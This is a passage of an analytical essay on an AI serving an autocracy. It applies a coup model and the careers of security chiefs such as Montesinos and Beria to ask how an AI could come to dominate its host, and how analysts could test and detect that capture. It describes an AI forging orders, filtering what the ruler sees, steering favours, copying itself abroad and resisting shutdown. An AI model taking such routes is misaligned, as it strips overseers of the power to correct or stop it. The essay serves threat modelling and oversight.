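Human guards often come from groups that the regime favours. Saddam recruited heavily from the area around his home town, Tikrit. Syria's army gave its advanced T-72 tanks first to the units closest to the Assad regime, which were led by members of the Assad family's Alawite minority. McMahon and Slantchev's explanation is that such officers have a large b, because they and their relatives would lose a great deal if the regime fell. This explanation doesn't assume that the officers are loyal by nature.

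The ruler counted the AI's lack of a clan in its favour, but an AI with no relatives who would lose their posts in a coup also has less reason to care who governs. It gets mostly electricity, chips and protection from him, and another ruler could supply the same.

An AI guard may also have less to fear. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, an article on the limits of law in controlling AI, Veitch (2025) argues that even the harshest state cannot threaten AI agents into compliance. They can act seditiously, "but they cannot be punished", and any loyalty they show is only simulated. If that makes c zero in McMahon and Slantchev's model, the outside threat no longer affects the decision, and the guard rebels whenever its chance of defeating the ruler is greater than b. In the example, that chance is 0.67 and b is 0.3, so the guard would rebel however large the outside threat was.

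Veitch goes too far, at least for an AI that pursues aims. Such an AI has a reason to avoid a power cut even if it feels no fear, because it can do less towards its aims without electricity. As long as the host can cut the power and the AI has few copies elsewhere, c is well above zero.

The table shows how far each of these differences could move the threshold in the example. Each row changes only one thing. The last row adds a possibility that the original model leaves out.

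| What changes | The guard rebels if the outside threat is |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Below 5.3 |
| It gets more from this ruler (b = 0.5) | Below 1.3 |
| A coup costs it twice as much (c = 0.2) | Below 1.7 |
| A coup costs it nothing (c = 0) | At any level |
| It is twice as competent (θ = 2) | Below 16 |
| It can disable half of the ruler's own defences | Below 8 |
| It has a copy abroad, worth 0.3 to it whenever it loses | Below 7.3 |

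The numbers are invented, but the directions of change hold for any values in the range where rebellion is tempting. A ruler in year one might be in the second or third row, because he controls machines that the AI cannot get elsewhere and could probably destroy it by cutting the power. By year three, the autocracy's AI has copies abroad and access to the log-in system that controls the guards' badges. Both raise the threshold, as does any improvement in the AI's abilities. Applying a model of generals to an AI is conjecture, but it gives an analyst a list of things to watch.

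The threshold also explains why the ruler could be in more danger if the foreign governments hunting the AI gave up. T would fall, and the AI would have less need of a working state around it. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that the sudden end of a threat could leave a ruler in grave danger from the army he had built to meet it, and that some rulers may therefore prefer to prolong a dispute.

### Guards who outlast the ruler

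A guard can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) points out that soldiers who never attempt a coup may still decline to stop an uprising. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime. Egypt's generals, for example, let President Hosni Mubarak fall in February 2011 and then took charge of the country. Paine concludes that a competent army will fight hard for a ruler only against radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime.

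The autocracy's AI would have a better chance of surviving a change of regime than most generals. New rulers would need electricity from their first night in power, and nobody else can run the grid. The AI would therefore have little reason to warn the ruler about colonels who planned to replace him and keep it running, but good reason to warn him about officials who planned to switch it off. From the AI's position, these officials are the equivalent of Paine's radicals, even if they are devoted to the ruler.

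The ruler could check for this bias by looking at which plots other people uncovered first. If the old security service kept finding conspiracies among the AI's allies that the AI had not reported, he would have reason to suspect that the AI was protecting those allies. This check only works while the security service still has its own informants.

An AI may not want to replace the ruler, because ministries obey his signature and soldiers recognize him. If he acts on whatever the AI reports, the AI already has much of what a coup could bring, without the effort or the risk. McMahon and Slantchev's model leaves this possibility out because its guard can only rebel or obey.

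### Whether dictators are the easiest route to power

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that an AI seeking power would look for this kind of ruler. In a passage from his book *Nexus* that Newwz Space reposted, he writes that the AI's easiest route to power would be "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius" rather than breaking out of a laboratory. Tiberius was a Roman emperor who relied on the commander of his guard. Harari observes that fiction mostly sets AI takeovers in democracies because authors there are interested in their own societies, while dictatorships usually discourage authors from criticising their rulers.

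He gives his reasons in the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In a centralised system, it has to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". He adds that Roman emperors and Soviet leaders never fell to democratic revolutions, but their subordinates could always overthrow them or turn them into puppets. An autocrat who gave AI too much power might become its puppet in the same way.

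Harari's critics have mostly attacked his general outlook. In *The Doom Nexus*, the historian Ferguson (2025) attributes the alarm about AI in Harari's book to shallow scholarship. This criticism is of the book as a whole, and the argument about dictators can be judged separately.

A more direct reply is that concentrated power also makes it easier to stop an AI. An autocrat who becomes suspicious can order a shutdown the same day, without a vote or a lawsuit. A democratic government might spend weeks arguing over who had the authority to order one, and the AI could use that time to copy itself.

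Both arguments depend on how many people can act alone. Suppose each of ten officials has a 20 per cent chance of noticing that the AI is deceiving them. If any one of them can order a shutdown, the chance that somebody will is 89 per cent. If all ten have to agree, the chance is about one in ten million. An equally perceptive ruler who decides alone has a 20 per cent chance. So a country with many institutions is safer than a dictatorship if any one of them can stop the AI, but less safe if they all have to agree. These figures assume that the officials judge independently. If they all read the same briefing, written by the AI, the ten together may be little more likely to notice the deception than one official would be.

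The institutions on Harari's list are better at blocking actions than at initiating them. A court or a governor could refuse to carry out an order that the AI had persuaded a president to give, which is the danger Harari describes. But few of these institutions could switch off an AI that the president wanted to keep running.

Democracies can also become dependent on AI, as the Pentagon did on Claude. Veitch argues that democratic institutions have never held large concentrations of economic power to account and will do no better with AI. Harari himself fears that bots could drown out the public debate that democracies depend on. But when an agency in a democracy is captured, outside rivals such as opposition parties and newspapers still gain by exposing it. In the autocracy, the people with the most to gain from exposing the AI would be plotters, whom the ruler has asked the AI to find.

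Harari's argument is therefore more convincing about who would notice a problem than about who could act on it. In year one, the autocrat's freedom to act quickly is an advantage because he still has officials who disagree with the AI and a working off switch. By year three, he has the same legal power to order a shutdown but fewer people around him who would tell him to use it.

### Soldiers who can refuse

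An autocrat who trusts the AI to watch his generals may next want it to replace some of their troops. This would remove limits on his power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Every government so far, even a totalitarian one, has needed people to staff its army, police and intelligence services. It cannot harm those people too badly, or the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand by while somebody else did. They can also refuse particular orders, alone or as a unit.

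Automation weakens both limits. Drones can replace soldiers who might refuse to attack a crowd that includes their relatives, and software that reads everyone's messages may let the state stop a protest before it starts. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state run by AI to one funded by oil. A government that does not need its people's taxes has less reason to listen to them, and one that also does not need their military service would have even less.

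Their main concern is for citizens, and an autocrat might read the same argument as a recommendation. But soldiers who can refuse orders also protect the ruler. In August 1991 the head of the KGB joined a coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow. If the KGB chief had commanded machines, nobody would have been able to refuse him.

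The danger would be a forged order. The AI could message the palace guard in the ruler's name, telling them to arrest the energy minister or keep engineers away from a substation. A human officer might find this odd and check in person. Automated units would check only for the right codes, which the AI manages. In McMahon and Slantchev's terms, replacing the officers with machines that the AI can direct would both reduce the ruler's defences and add to the AI's resources.

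The ruler could automate the cameras on the border and still keep people in the units that guard the palace and the two data centres. Their officers would take unusual orders only in person, and their weapons would work without a network. Those officers could stage a coup, which is why he wanted the AI to watch them. But he would know much more about their aims than about the AI's, and he could promote or dismiss them without asking the AI.

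## Comparing the AI with security chiefs who gained power over their rulers

Some rulers have depended on a security chief who kept the secret files, had informants in every ministry and decided what the ruler read each morning. By its third year in the autocracy, the AI does all of this. Five such chiefs, whose careers ended in different ways, show how a servant in that position gains power and how a ruler can take it back. They are Joseph Fouché in Napoleon's France, Lavrentiy Beria in the Soviet Union, J. Edgar Hoover in the United States, Kim Jae-gyu in South Korea and Vladimiro Montesinos in Peru.

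### Fouché, Beria, Hoover and Kim

Fouché became minister of police in 1799 and built a network of informers that reached into Napoleon's own household. Napoleon never relied on him alone, and also received reports from the Paris prefect of police, the gendarmerie and the officials who opened private letters. In 1810 Napoleon learned that Fouché had been secretly sounding out Britain about peace, and dismissed him. But he let Fouché stay on for some days to put his papers in order, and the next minister, Savary, wrote in his memoirs that Fouché spent them burning nearly everything of use. Two years later an escaped prisoner, General Malet, falsely announced that Napoleon had died in Russia, and Malet's men arrested Savary in bed. The coup failed within hours, but the police had not known it was being planned. Fouché returned to office in 1815 and, after Waterloo, helped force Napoleon to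 abdicate.

Beria ran the Soviet secret police from 1938 and later oversaw the atomic bomb project. He never controlled Stalin, who gave the security ministries to other men after the war and in 1951 ordered an investigation that threatened Beria's allies in Georgia. Beria became most dangerous after Stalin's death in March 1953, when he took over a merged ministry that commanded the police, the border guards and the other leaders' bodyguards.

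Hoover directed the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in 1972, under eight presidents. His files held material on politicians' private lives, and the politicians knew it. In 1970 President Nixon approved a plan for more aggressive domestic spying, then withdrew it when Hoover objected. The next year Nixon wanted him to retire, but said on a White House tape that he worried Hoover might bring the president down with him, and left him in his post. Blackmail only partly explains why Hoover lasted so long. Beverly Gage's biography *G-Man* (2022) stresses how popular he was with the public and with both parties for most of his career, which made dismissing him politically risky whatever his files contained.

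Kim directed the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA) for President Park Chung-hee, an old friend from the same town. Kim's rival Cha Ji-cheol built the presidential guard up to the size of an army division, with its own tanks and helicopters, according to *Inner circle collapses* (Breen, 2015). Cha also took control of Park's diary and moved the KCIA's briefing from the start of the day to the afternoon. On 26 October 1979, Park and Cha criticised Kim over dinner for being soft on protesters. Kim left the room, came back with a gun and shot them both. He then went with the army's chief of staff to the defence ministry instead of his own headquarters, and soldiers arrested him once the chief of staff learned that Kim was the killer. The government hanged him in May 1980.

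Historians still disagree about why Kim did it. He told the court that he wanted to restore democracy, while the military investigators said he was resentful and wanted power. Yang (2023), in *Kim Chae-gyu syndrome*, thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between, since the feud with Cha was old and Kim had no serious plan for taking over the government. A court is now retrying the case. Seoul Shinmun's *‘10·26 사건’ 김재규 재심 12월 선고…검찰 “내란 목적, 사형 유지해달라* (2026) reports that prosecutors cite martial law and a planned revolutionary committee as proof of insurrection, and that the verdict is due on 16 December.

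### Montesinos and his receipts

Montesinos is the best documented of the five because he kept records of his dealings. He had left the Peruvian army in disgrace, accused of selling secrets to the United States, and had worked as a lawyer for drug dealers. When Alberto Fujimori, a newcomer to politics with no real party, won the presidency in 1990, Montesinos became his adviser and ran the intelligence service. Fujimori lacked contacts in the army, and the army had lost much of its prestige, so Montesinos was useful to both as a go-between. Within a year, retired generals warned American intelligence officers that the intelligence service was in effect running the state.

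Montesinos made the people he bribed sign contracts and receipts, and he filmed many of the meetings. Peru's Congress holds more than 1,600 of the tapes. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses his records to work out what he paid for control. It combines transcripts of 66 meetings with receipts, testimony and interviews, covering 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos's main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

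| Check on the government | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 | Some of them |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Enough for a majority in Congress |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because the records do not show how often he paid them. Even so, television cost about ten times as much as either of the others. The largest channel received five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined.

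Owners of television channels were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month would not have tempted them. McMillan and Zoido think this explains only part of the gap in bribes, since the channels were deep in debt. They mainly attribute the gap to how much damage each person could do alone. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos bought twelve members who changed party, plus five who stayed in their parties and informed on their colleagues. This gave him votes to spare, so no single politician could charge much. Similarly, he needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges. But any channel he had not bought could broadcast a scandal to the whole country, so each owner could hold out for a high price.

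McMillan and Zoido add that television mattered more because the other checks depended on it. A judge who exposed corruption needed somebody to report it. Citizens could bring down the government only by acting together, and each had to know that the others had seen the same evidence. McMillan and Zoido conclude that the news media were the strongest check on the government.

The bribes show what Montesinos believed, and he could be wrong. He left one cable channel, Channel N, unbribed. Its owners may have been incorruptible, or he may have thought a channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers was harmless. In September 2000 his bookkeeper took a tape of him paying an opposition congressman $15,000, and two other congressmen obtained it. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who could not afford a subscription. The bribed channels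 soon broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and police arrested Montesinos in Venezuela.

Exposure alone might not have been enough to bring Fujimori down. Economic growth had slowed, and his third election had been so plainly rigged that people were already protesting. In Ukraine the same year, an opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in office.

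Until the end, Fujimori could not safely dismiss Montesinos, because the tapes could destroy Fujimori as well. When he finally threatened to do so, Montesinos answered that he could "set the prairie on fire". But the tapes also showed Montesinos committing crimes, so he could use that threat only when he had little left to lose. Day to day, he relied on smaller forms of leverage. He paid people in monthly instalments, which gave them a reason to stay loyal, and he controlled army promotions. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 of the top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the military academy.

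The price list suggests asking how many of the autocracy's officials the AI would have to win over. If ten ministers decide its future by majority vote, it needs only six, but if ten inspectors can each take evidence straight to the ruler, it has to win over or deceive all ten. The inspectors are therefore the better protection, even if each has less authority than a minister.

Favours may be easier to observe than intentions, so an analyst could also look at whom the AI helps. Suppose it gives the air force chief twice the computing time he asked for, finds a hospital place for a site director's mother, and does nothing for the energy minister. It may see the first two as able to hurt it and the minister as isolated. This is conjecture, and the AI could misjudge people as badly as Montesinos misjudged Channel N.

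### The five compared

| Chief | What he knew | What the ruler could not do without him | Who else reported to the ruler | What stopped him or failed to | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouché | Plots and court secrets | Follow plots as well | Paris prefect, gendarmerie, letter-openers | Napoleon heard of his secret talks from others | Dismissal in 1810, return in 1815, exile in 1816 |
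| Beria | Other leaders' secrets and crimes | Little under Stalin | Rival security ministries until 1953 | The army, which he did not command | Arrest and execution in 1953 |
| Hoover | Politicians' private lives | Keep the FBI's public support | Attorney general, CIA, military intelligence | No president risked dismissing him | Death in office in 1972 |
| Montesinos | Who had taken bribes, with proof | Hold Congress and the army together | Hardly anyone he did not influence | A stolen tape and one unbribed channel | Flight in 2000, then prison |
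| Kim | The opposition's plans and the regime's crimes | Little, since Park often changed KCIA directors | Cha's guard and two army commands | The guard failed to protect Park, but the army arrested Kim | Execution in 1980 |

Fujimori was in the worst position of these rulers because he had almost nobody to ask besides his security chief. Napoleon could hear about Fouché, his police minister, from several people Fouché did not employ, and he dismissed Fouché twice. The number of independent sources a ruler had seems to have mattered more than the quality of the chief's files, although five cases are too few to prove it.

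Kim's case shows that leverage is not the only measure of the danger a servant poses. Park could have replaced him the next morning, so by the tests of dependence Kim was weak. But Park had come to dinner at a KCIA safe house where Kim's agents were on duty, and Kim shot him there. An AI that the host could easily do without might still control the locks on the ruler's residence or the flight system of his aircraft.

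### How rulers removed their chiefs

Stalin removed two of his security chiefs in stages, and neither got a chance to use what he knew. In September 1936 he moved Genrikh Yagoda from the secret police to the ministry of communications, and he had him arrested the following spring. He gave the next chief, Nikolai Yezhov, a second ministry to run and then made Beria his deputy. By the time Yezhov resigned in November 1938, Beria was ready to take over the agency. Police arrested Yezhov five months later.

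A dismissed chief who stays free can be a problem for years. Yang notes that Park routinely sacked KCIA directors when public anger rose, which also kept the agency in line. One of them, Kim Hyeong-wook, went to the United States, testified against Park before Congress and wrote his memoirs. Breen reports that the KCIA murdered him. A dismissed AI with a copy abroad would be in a similar position, and it would be harder to find.

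Beria's colleagues had a harder task than Stalin, because by June 1953 Beria's ministry guarded the Kremlin and controlled the government's telephones. Nikita Khrushchev, who did not yet lead the country, sounded out the others in private, one at a time. They needed armed men who took no orders from Beria, and the army could provide them.

On 26 June the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, helped bring General Kirill Moskalenko and several other officers into the Kremlin in government cars, so that the guards would not search them for weapons. They waited near the room where the leaders were meeting. When the premier, Georgy Malenkov, gave a signal, they came in with Marshal Georgy Zhukov and seized Beria, who had expected an ordinary meeting.

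Beria's men still guarded the building, so the officers held him inside until nightfall and then drove him to an army prison. Tanks moved into Moscow in case the ministry's own troops tried to free him. One of his deputies took over the ministry, which gave its staff somebody else to obey. A secret court sentenced Beria to death that December. Most of the accounts were written by participants, who disagree on details and on who deserved the credit, but the main steps are not in doubt.

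The plotters against Beria had a force he did not control, a way to talk that he could not overhear, surprise, and somebody ready to run his ministry. In year one, the autocracy has all of these against the AI. By year three, the AI runs the telephones and door badges, manages the link that shows where army units are, and does work that nobody else is ready to take over. The ruler could still find officers who take orders in person. But locking Beria in a cell was enough to end his power, and this most important part of the arrest has no equivalent for the AI.

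Each person who joins a plan against the AI makes surprise harder to achieve. If each participant has a 3 per cent chance of giving the plan away to the AI, it stays secret 83 per cent of the time with six participants but only 54 per cent with twenty. Napoleon gave up surprise entirely when he let Fouché put his papers in order before leaving office. A host would make the same mistake if it asked its AI to prepare an orderly handover.

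### Divided and unified secret police

Rulers can prevent some of these crises by splitting the secret police into rival agencies, but doing so weakens their defence against popular uprisings. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, calls this trade-off the "coercive dilemma". The best defence against a coup is several agencies that compete with each other and recruit from a narrow social group, whereas the best defence against an uprising is a single agency that recruits widely, because it will know more about the population.

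Divided agencies collect worse intelligence, so they cannot pick out opponents early and precisely. Their agents also have reasons to use more violence. A unified agency can rely more on surveillance, notices new threats sooner and tends to kill fewer people, but it can overthrow the ruler more easily. *Dictators and their Secret Police* finds that rulers choose between the two based on which threat looks greatest when they take power.

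South Korea tried both divided and unified security services. Greitens lists four main agencies under Park, with no authority coordinating them. Cha, the guard commander, gained favour over Kim, the intelligence chief, by being tougher on protesters, which fits the account of divided agencies. The division did not save Park, and the rivalry may have contributed to his killing. But the division did stop Kim from taking over, because another agency was able to arrest him. That agency's commander, Chun Doo-hwan, then seized power and put the security services under a single command.

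An autocrat who gives the AI every agency's files unintentionally unifies his secret police. The agencies may remain formally separate, but they all read the same analysis. He gets the benefits of a unified service, such as early warning of unrest, but loses the rival agencies that would have reported on its chief. Giving each agency its own copy of the AI would not restore the rivalry, because the copies would probably share the same aims.

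The AI also removes a protection that rulers had even against unified services, whose many employees could notice what their leaders were doing and talk about it. East Germany's Stasi had about one officer for every 166 people, or one officer or informant for every 67. An AI could watch as many people with a small maintenance crew.

### The chiefs who never became powerful

Most famous security chiefs gained power or did something terrible. Suppose 100 men have held such posts and 10 of them came to dominate their rulers. If historians have written biographies of 8 of those 10 and of 9 of the other 90, somebody who reads all 17 books will think that almost half of security chiefs come to dominate their rulers, when only a tenth did.

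Yagoda and Yezhov are well known because of the people they killed, not because Stalin had difficulty removing them. Many less notorious chiefs retired or moved to an embassy. The five cases here are even less useful for estimating how often chiefs take over, because they were chosen for their different endings.

The record may also be biased in the other direction, because a chief who controlled a ruler quietly, left no tapes and died of natural causes might look like a loyal official in the archives. Historians would know much less about Montesinos if his bookkeeper had stayed loyal. So an analyst should not assume that capture is common because the stories are vivid, or that it is rare because most chiefs seem to have obeyed.

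### What carries over to an AI

The AI would have the same three advantages as these chiefs, probably to a greater degree. It has the files, and unlike Hoover it could search all of them in minutes for whatever would embarrass a particular minister. It has access to the places where officials meet and talk. Montesinos had 25 screens showing live pictures from hidden cameras in the presidential palace, Congress, the courts and elsewhere, and the AI could watch them all at once, which no one man could do. The AI can also control what the ruler sees, as Cha did when he moved Kim's briefing to the afternoon. It might only need to put a report tenth in the morning summary, rather than suppress it.

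Presidents who were unwilling to dismiss Hoover could wait for him to die, but a host cannot expect its AI to die of old age. The closest equivalent is that newer models may surpass it.

The AI might also lack the personal ambition that exposed some chiefs. In 1997 a television channel reported that Montesinos's tax returns showed an income far above his government salary, and investigators later traced more than $200 million to his foreign bank accounts. An AI that wanted computing power would be taking something the host already gives it, so theft might look like ordinary use. But an AI may not resent a rival as Kim did, in which case the host has less reason to fear that an insult will provoke a sudden attack.

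Fear of arrest restrained most of these men, and Montesinos fled when arrest became likely. An AI has a similar reason for caution only while cutting off its electricity would threaten most of what it has.

Human security chiefs also needed helpers. Montesinos depended on a bookkeeper, camera technicians and more than a thousand people who took his money, and one of them ruined him by stealing an incriminating tape. An AI can keep its own accounts, so there may be nobody who can steal such evidence. The host can partly make up for this by using equipment the AI does not manage to record everything that enters and leaves the data centres, and by giving the recordings to people who gain nothing from the AI's success.

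## Deciding whether the host has been captured

A host state has been captured when it can no longer overrule the AI and no person or institution that could help it do so remains outside the AI's control. Peru could still remove Montesinos in 2000 because one bookkeeper and one television channel were outside his control. Officials would struggle to check whether a host meets this definition, because it doesn't specify which orders count, how long to wait for them to work, or whose account of the results to trust.

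### A definition that officials can test

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) fills these gaps. It concerns governments that let AI agents run the computing infrastructure on which other AI runs. The government first declares a function it must keep, which can be observing, allocating, restricting, terminating or recovering some kind of AI work. It then specifies a deadline, how long the effect must last, which failures the function must survive, and what independent evidence would show that it had worked.

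For its most important function, the autocracy might write:

| Element | The autocracy's entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Terminate |
| AI work it covers | Every copy of the AI in the two state data centres |
| Deadline | One hour after the ruler's order |
| How long the effect must last | 30 days without a restart |
| Failures it must survive | Telephones and door badges both fail, and one site director is missing |
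| Evidence | Mechanical meters, read by staff from outside the cyber service |

If the second entry covered every copy of the AI in the world, the autocracy would probably fail in year three, when a power cut has only a 40 per cent chance of ending the AI. The failures also have to occur together. A courier can replace the telephones and a metal key can replace the badges, but if the courier is the only person with a key, the plan may not survive both failures at once.

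A path counts as independent if none of the listed failures disables it and the AI cannot alter, suppress, impersonate or revoke any part of it, including the people, power supply and identity checks it relies on. A simple automatic timer can be independent. A log-in at another ministry isn't independent if it checks names against a list that the AI manages, even if officials call it an "emergency" log-in.

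Sahoo and Shenk then distinguish four conditions. An intervention is dependent if its route passes through the AI, as the ruler's order does when it travels over the telephone network. A host can need the AI's work without being dependent in this sense. The function is exposed if any of the listed emergencies would leave no independent path. A control failure is an attempt that misses the deadline, doesn't last, or lacks the required evidence. Capture is a control failure that no independent path can correct.

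Suppose the ruler orders the power cut off, and an hour later the meters still show 100 megawatts. If engineers break a lock the next morning and open the breakers by hand, the host has recovered from a control failure. If the guards and engineers are all acting on orders the AI forged, and the ruler has no other way to reach anyone who could help, the AI has captured that function.

A host can be exposed for years while the AI obeys every order. An auditor can find exposure by inspecting cables, keys and lists of names, as in the access audit, but can detect capture only when an order fails. A successful stop shows that the AI had not captured the function that day. A failed stop is not conclusive, because another path that nobody tried might have worked.

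The definitions are more useful than the evidence behind them. Sahoo and Shenk analysed a small model by hand and report no code or experiments. They say the model shows only a precursor of capture, and doesn't show how often either the precursor or capture itself happens. They wrote mainly with lawful civilian authorities in mind, so their definitions fit an autocrat somewhat less well.

A harder problem is that their specification omits cost. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the relevant question is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, not whether they keep a nominal right to.

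The autocracy can account for disruption by writing a second specification, for recovery, that requires human dispatchers to restore power to hospitals and waterworks within two days. It would miss that deadline by almost 300 days. But training dispatchers is a path to recovery that the AI need not control, so the host is in serious trouble but not captured.

### How economists measured captured states

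Economists have studied captured states since the 1990s, though the captors were companies. *Seize the state, seize the day*, a 2000 World Bank working paper by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, examined the countries that had recently left communism. In many of them, some firms had shaped the rules to their own advantage, doing considerable harm to everyone else.

*State Capture in Transition*, by Hellman and Kaufmann, distinguishes state capture from administrative corruption. A firm that bribes an inspector to ignore a law is corrupting the administration, while a firm that pays to have the law written its way is capturing the state, regardless of how much either pays. Hellman and Kaufmann later explained the research to a South African judicial inquiry.

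The researchers measured capture by surveying nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries in 1999. They asked managers whether private payments to officials in parliament, the executive, the criminal and civil courts, the central bank and political parties had directly and significantly affected their business. They called firms that made such payments themselves "captor firms".

In high-capture countries, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to report that their property rights had become more secure. But firms overall grew less than half as fast in these countries as in low-capture countries, where captor firms gained little. The comparison doesn't prove that capture caused the slow growth, since weak courts might have caused both.

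Hellman and Schankerman (2000), in *Intervention, corruption and capture*, used the same survey to measure capture in two parts: the share of firms significantly affected by the sale of laws and decrees, and the share of those firms that were not buying them. If 40 firms in 100 were affected and four of the 40 were buyers, capture would be 40 per cent widespread and 90 per cent concentrated. Concentration matters because influence does less harm when many competing firms have it.

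Hellman and Kaufmann stress that capture is often legal, because the captors influence what the law says. An AI that drafts an inspection rule is therefore more worrying than one that gets round it, even if the drafting breaks no law. The survey also questioned the firms that lost out. An analyst could likewise ask the autocracy's factories and hospitals which decrees had hurt them, and count how many of those decrees gave the AI electricity, chips or access. With only one AI to benefit, concentration would be close to its maximum from the start, so the analyst would mostly need to know how widespread the effects were.

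Getting candid answers would be difficult. The survey relied on face-to-face interviews, and managers in Uzbekistan, a dictatorship, expressed about as much confidence in their property rights as managers in Poland. The Uzbek managers may have been sincere or just careful about what they said. People in the autocracy would have even more reason to be careful, because the AI listens to their phone calls.

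State capture by firms also falls short of the strict definition. Russia was a standard example in the 1990s, but in 2003 its government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, and then broke up his oil company. The state still had police and prosecutors he didn't control. But the economists' concept doesn't require bribes. *State Capture Analysis*, a World Bank guide to measuring state capture, also counts power that private actors gain by controlling resources or threatening violence, which is closer to what an AI running the grid could do.

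### Signs and their innocent explanations

Few analysts could order a test of the host's off switch, so most would have to rely on indirect signs. Every sign below also has an explanation that doesn't involve capture.

| Sign | Visible from | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop order does not take effect | Inside | A jammed breaker, or staff who ignored the order | Send different staff to repeat it by hand |
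| Work that staff stopped starts again | Inside | Ordinary software restarts failed programs | Disable that software and repeat the stop |
| Independent experts lose their posts | Inside | Budget cuts or retirement | See whether experts who favour the AI left at the same rate |
| Nobody can explain a decision | Inside | A difficult subject or poor record-keeping | Have people reconstruct an old decision from paper files |
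| The ruler receives only one option | Inside | Shortage of time | Ask for the best rejected option and who rejected it |
| Power and chips go to the AI during shortages | Outside | The ruler wants more cyber operations | See whether the supply falls when the operations end |
| Policy serves the AI at the host's expense | Outside | Ideology, bribery or a mistake | Look for another group that gains |
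| The host refuses inspections | Outside | States guard military secrets | Compare its answer for sites without the AI |
| Officials lose office after opposing the AI | Outside | A factional purge | Compare them with officials who opposed the ruler on other matters |
| New contracts keep widening the AI's tasks | Outside | The AI does good work | See whether anybody ever narrows them |

Several of the signs visible from outside resemble those in *Signals in the Noise*, which examines how outsiders could detect loss of control from public records. It recommends watching for purchasing that shifts to fewer suppliers, budgets that depart from the stated strategy, and contract changes that gradually expand what an AI system is allowed to do. Procurement and budget records often go back decades, so an analyst can compare the years before and after the AI arrived. An autocracy would publish fewer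 such records than a democracy, though its trading partners may keep some of their own.

The paper concedes that many of the most telling signs are visible only from inside the host state, such as whether an AI's recommendations depart from what commanders intended. Insiders may miss them too. In the paper's invented example, a defence ministry lets an AI manage military supplies, and for six months the AI gives satisfactory answers whenever officials question its choices. They discover the damage when forward units run short in combat. The paper's methods remain untested against a real loss of control because nobody has confirmed one.

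A lack of publicly reported AI failures is weak evidence that the host has not been captured. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state was more capable and more digital, after allowing for the growth of each country's AI industry. Capable states may have fewer failures, or they may deal with them internally before the public hears, and the records don't show which. Niu suggests looking instead at how decisions reach the top: whether anyone can audit the evidence, how many options remain by the final meeting, and whether officials still have a way to object.

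### From signs to a probability

An analyst who sees one of these signs should raise the estimated chance of capture, but usually by less than they intuitively would. If 100 of 1,000 hosts are captured and the other 900 merely depend on the AI's work, the chance that any given host is captured is 10 per cent before the analyst looks at any signs.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hosts have been captured, and that some sign, perhaps the loss of independent experts, appears in 80 per cent of captured hosts and 40 per cent of the others. The sign would then appear in 80 captured hosts and 360 others, so seeing it raises the chance that a host has been captured from 10 per cent to only 18 per cent. Three independent signs of this strength would appear together in about 51 captured hosts and 58 others, which would raise the chance to 47 per cent.

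A rarer sign can be stronger evidence than all three. If one appears in 50 per cent of captured hosts and only 2 per cent of the others, 50 captured hosts and 18 others would show it, so 74 per cent of the hosts showing it would be captured. A stop that fails twice when independent engineers try it by hand might be such a sign. By contrast, nearly every autocracy refuses inspections. If 95 per cent of captured hosts and 90 per cent of the others did so, a refusal would raise the estimate from 10 to about 10.5 per cent.

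The general rule is easiest to write in odds, which are the chance of capture divided by the chance of no capture:

odds after = odds before × (share of captured hosts with the sign ÷ share of other hosts with the sign)

The starting estimate matters as much as the signs, as the table shows.

| Starting estimate | One common sign (80% and 40%) | Three common signs | One rare sign (50% and 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
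| 2% | 4% | 14% | 34% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 74% |
| 30% | 46% | 77% | 91% |

All these figures are illustrative, because no government has a sample of sheltered AIs from which to estimate them. Two sensible analysts could start at 2 and 30 per cent, but writing the numbers down still helps them see whether they disagree about the signs or only about the starting estimate.

Signs that an analyst looks for and doesn't find are also evidence. Suppose an analyst checks for ten independent signs, each as common as the loss of experts, and finds four. Counting only those four would put the chance of capture at 64 per cent. But a host that merely depended on the AI would show four of the ten on average, and a captured one would show eight, so counting the six missing signs brings the estimate below 1 per cent. Intelligence reports tend to list only the signs that analysts found, so a reader should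 ask what else they looked for.

### Signs that share a source

An analyst can multiply signs together only if they are independent both among captured hosts and among hosts that have not been captured. Suppose an exiled official says that experts are disappearing, that the ruler sees only one option and that nobody can explain the new grid plan. If the exile is lying or bitter, all three reports may be wrong. An analyst who treated them as independent would reach 47 per cent from one person's account.

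Signs can share a cause even when different people report them. A budget crisis could remove independent experts, leave too few staff to record the reasons for decisions, and push the ministries to give the AI more work. Once the first sign has appeared, the other two are likely whether or not the host has been captured. If each then appeared in 90 per cent of captured hosts and 80 per cent of the others, all three together would raise the estimated probability of capture from 10 to 22 per cent.

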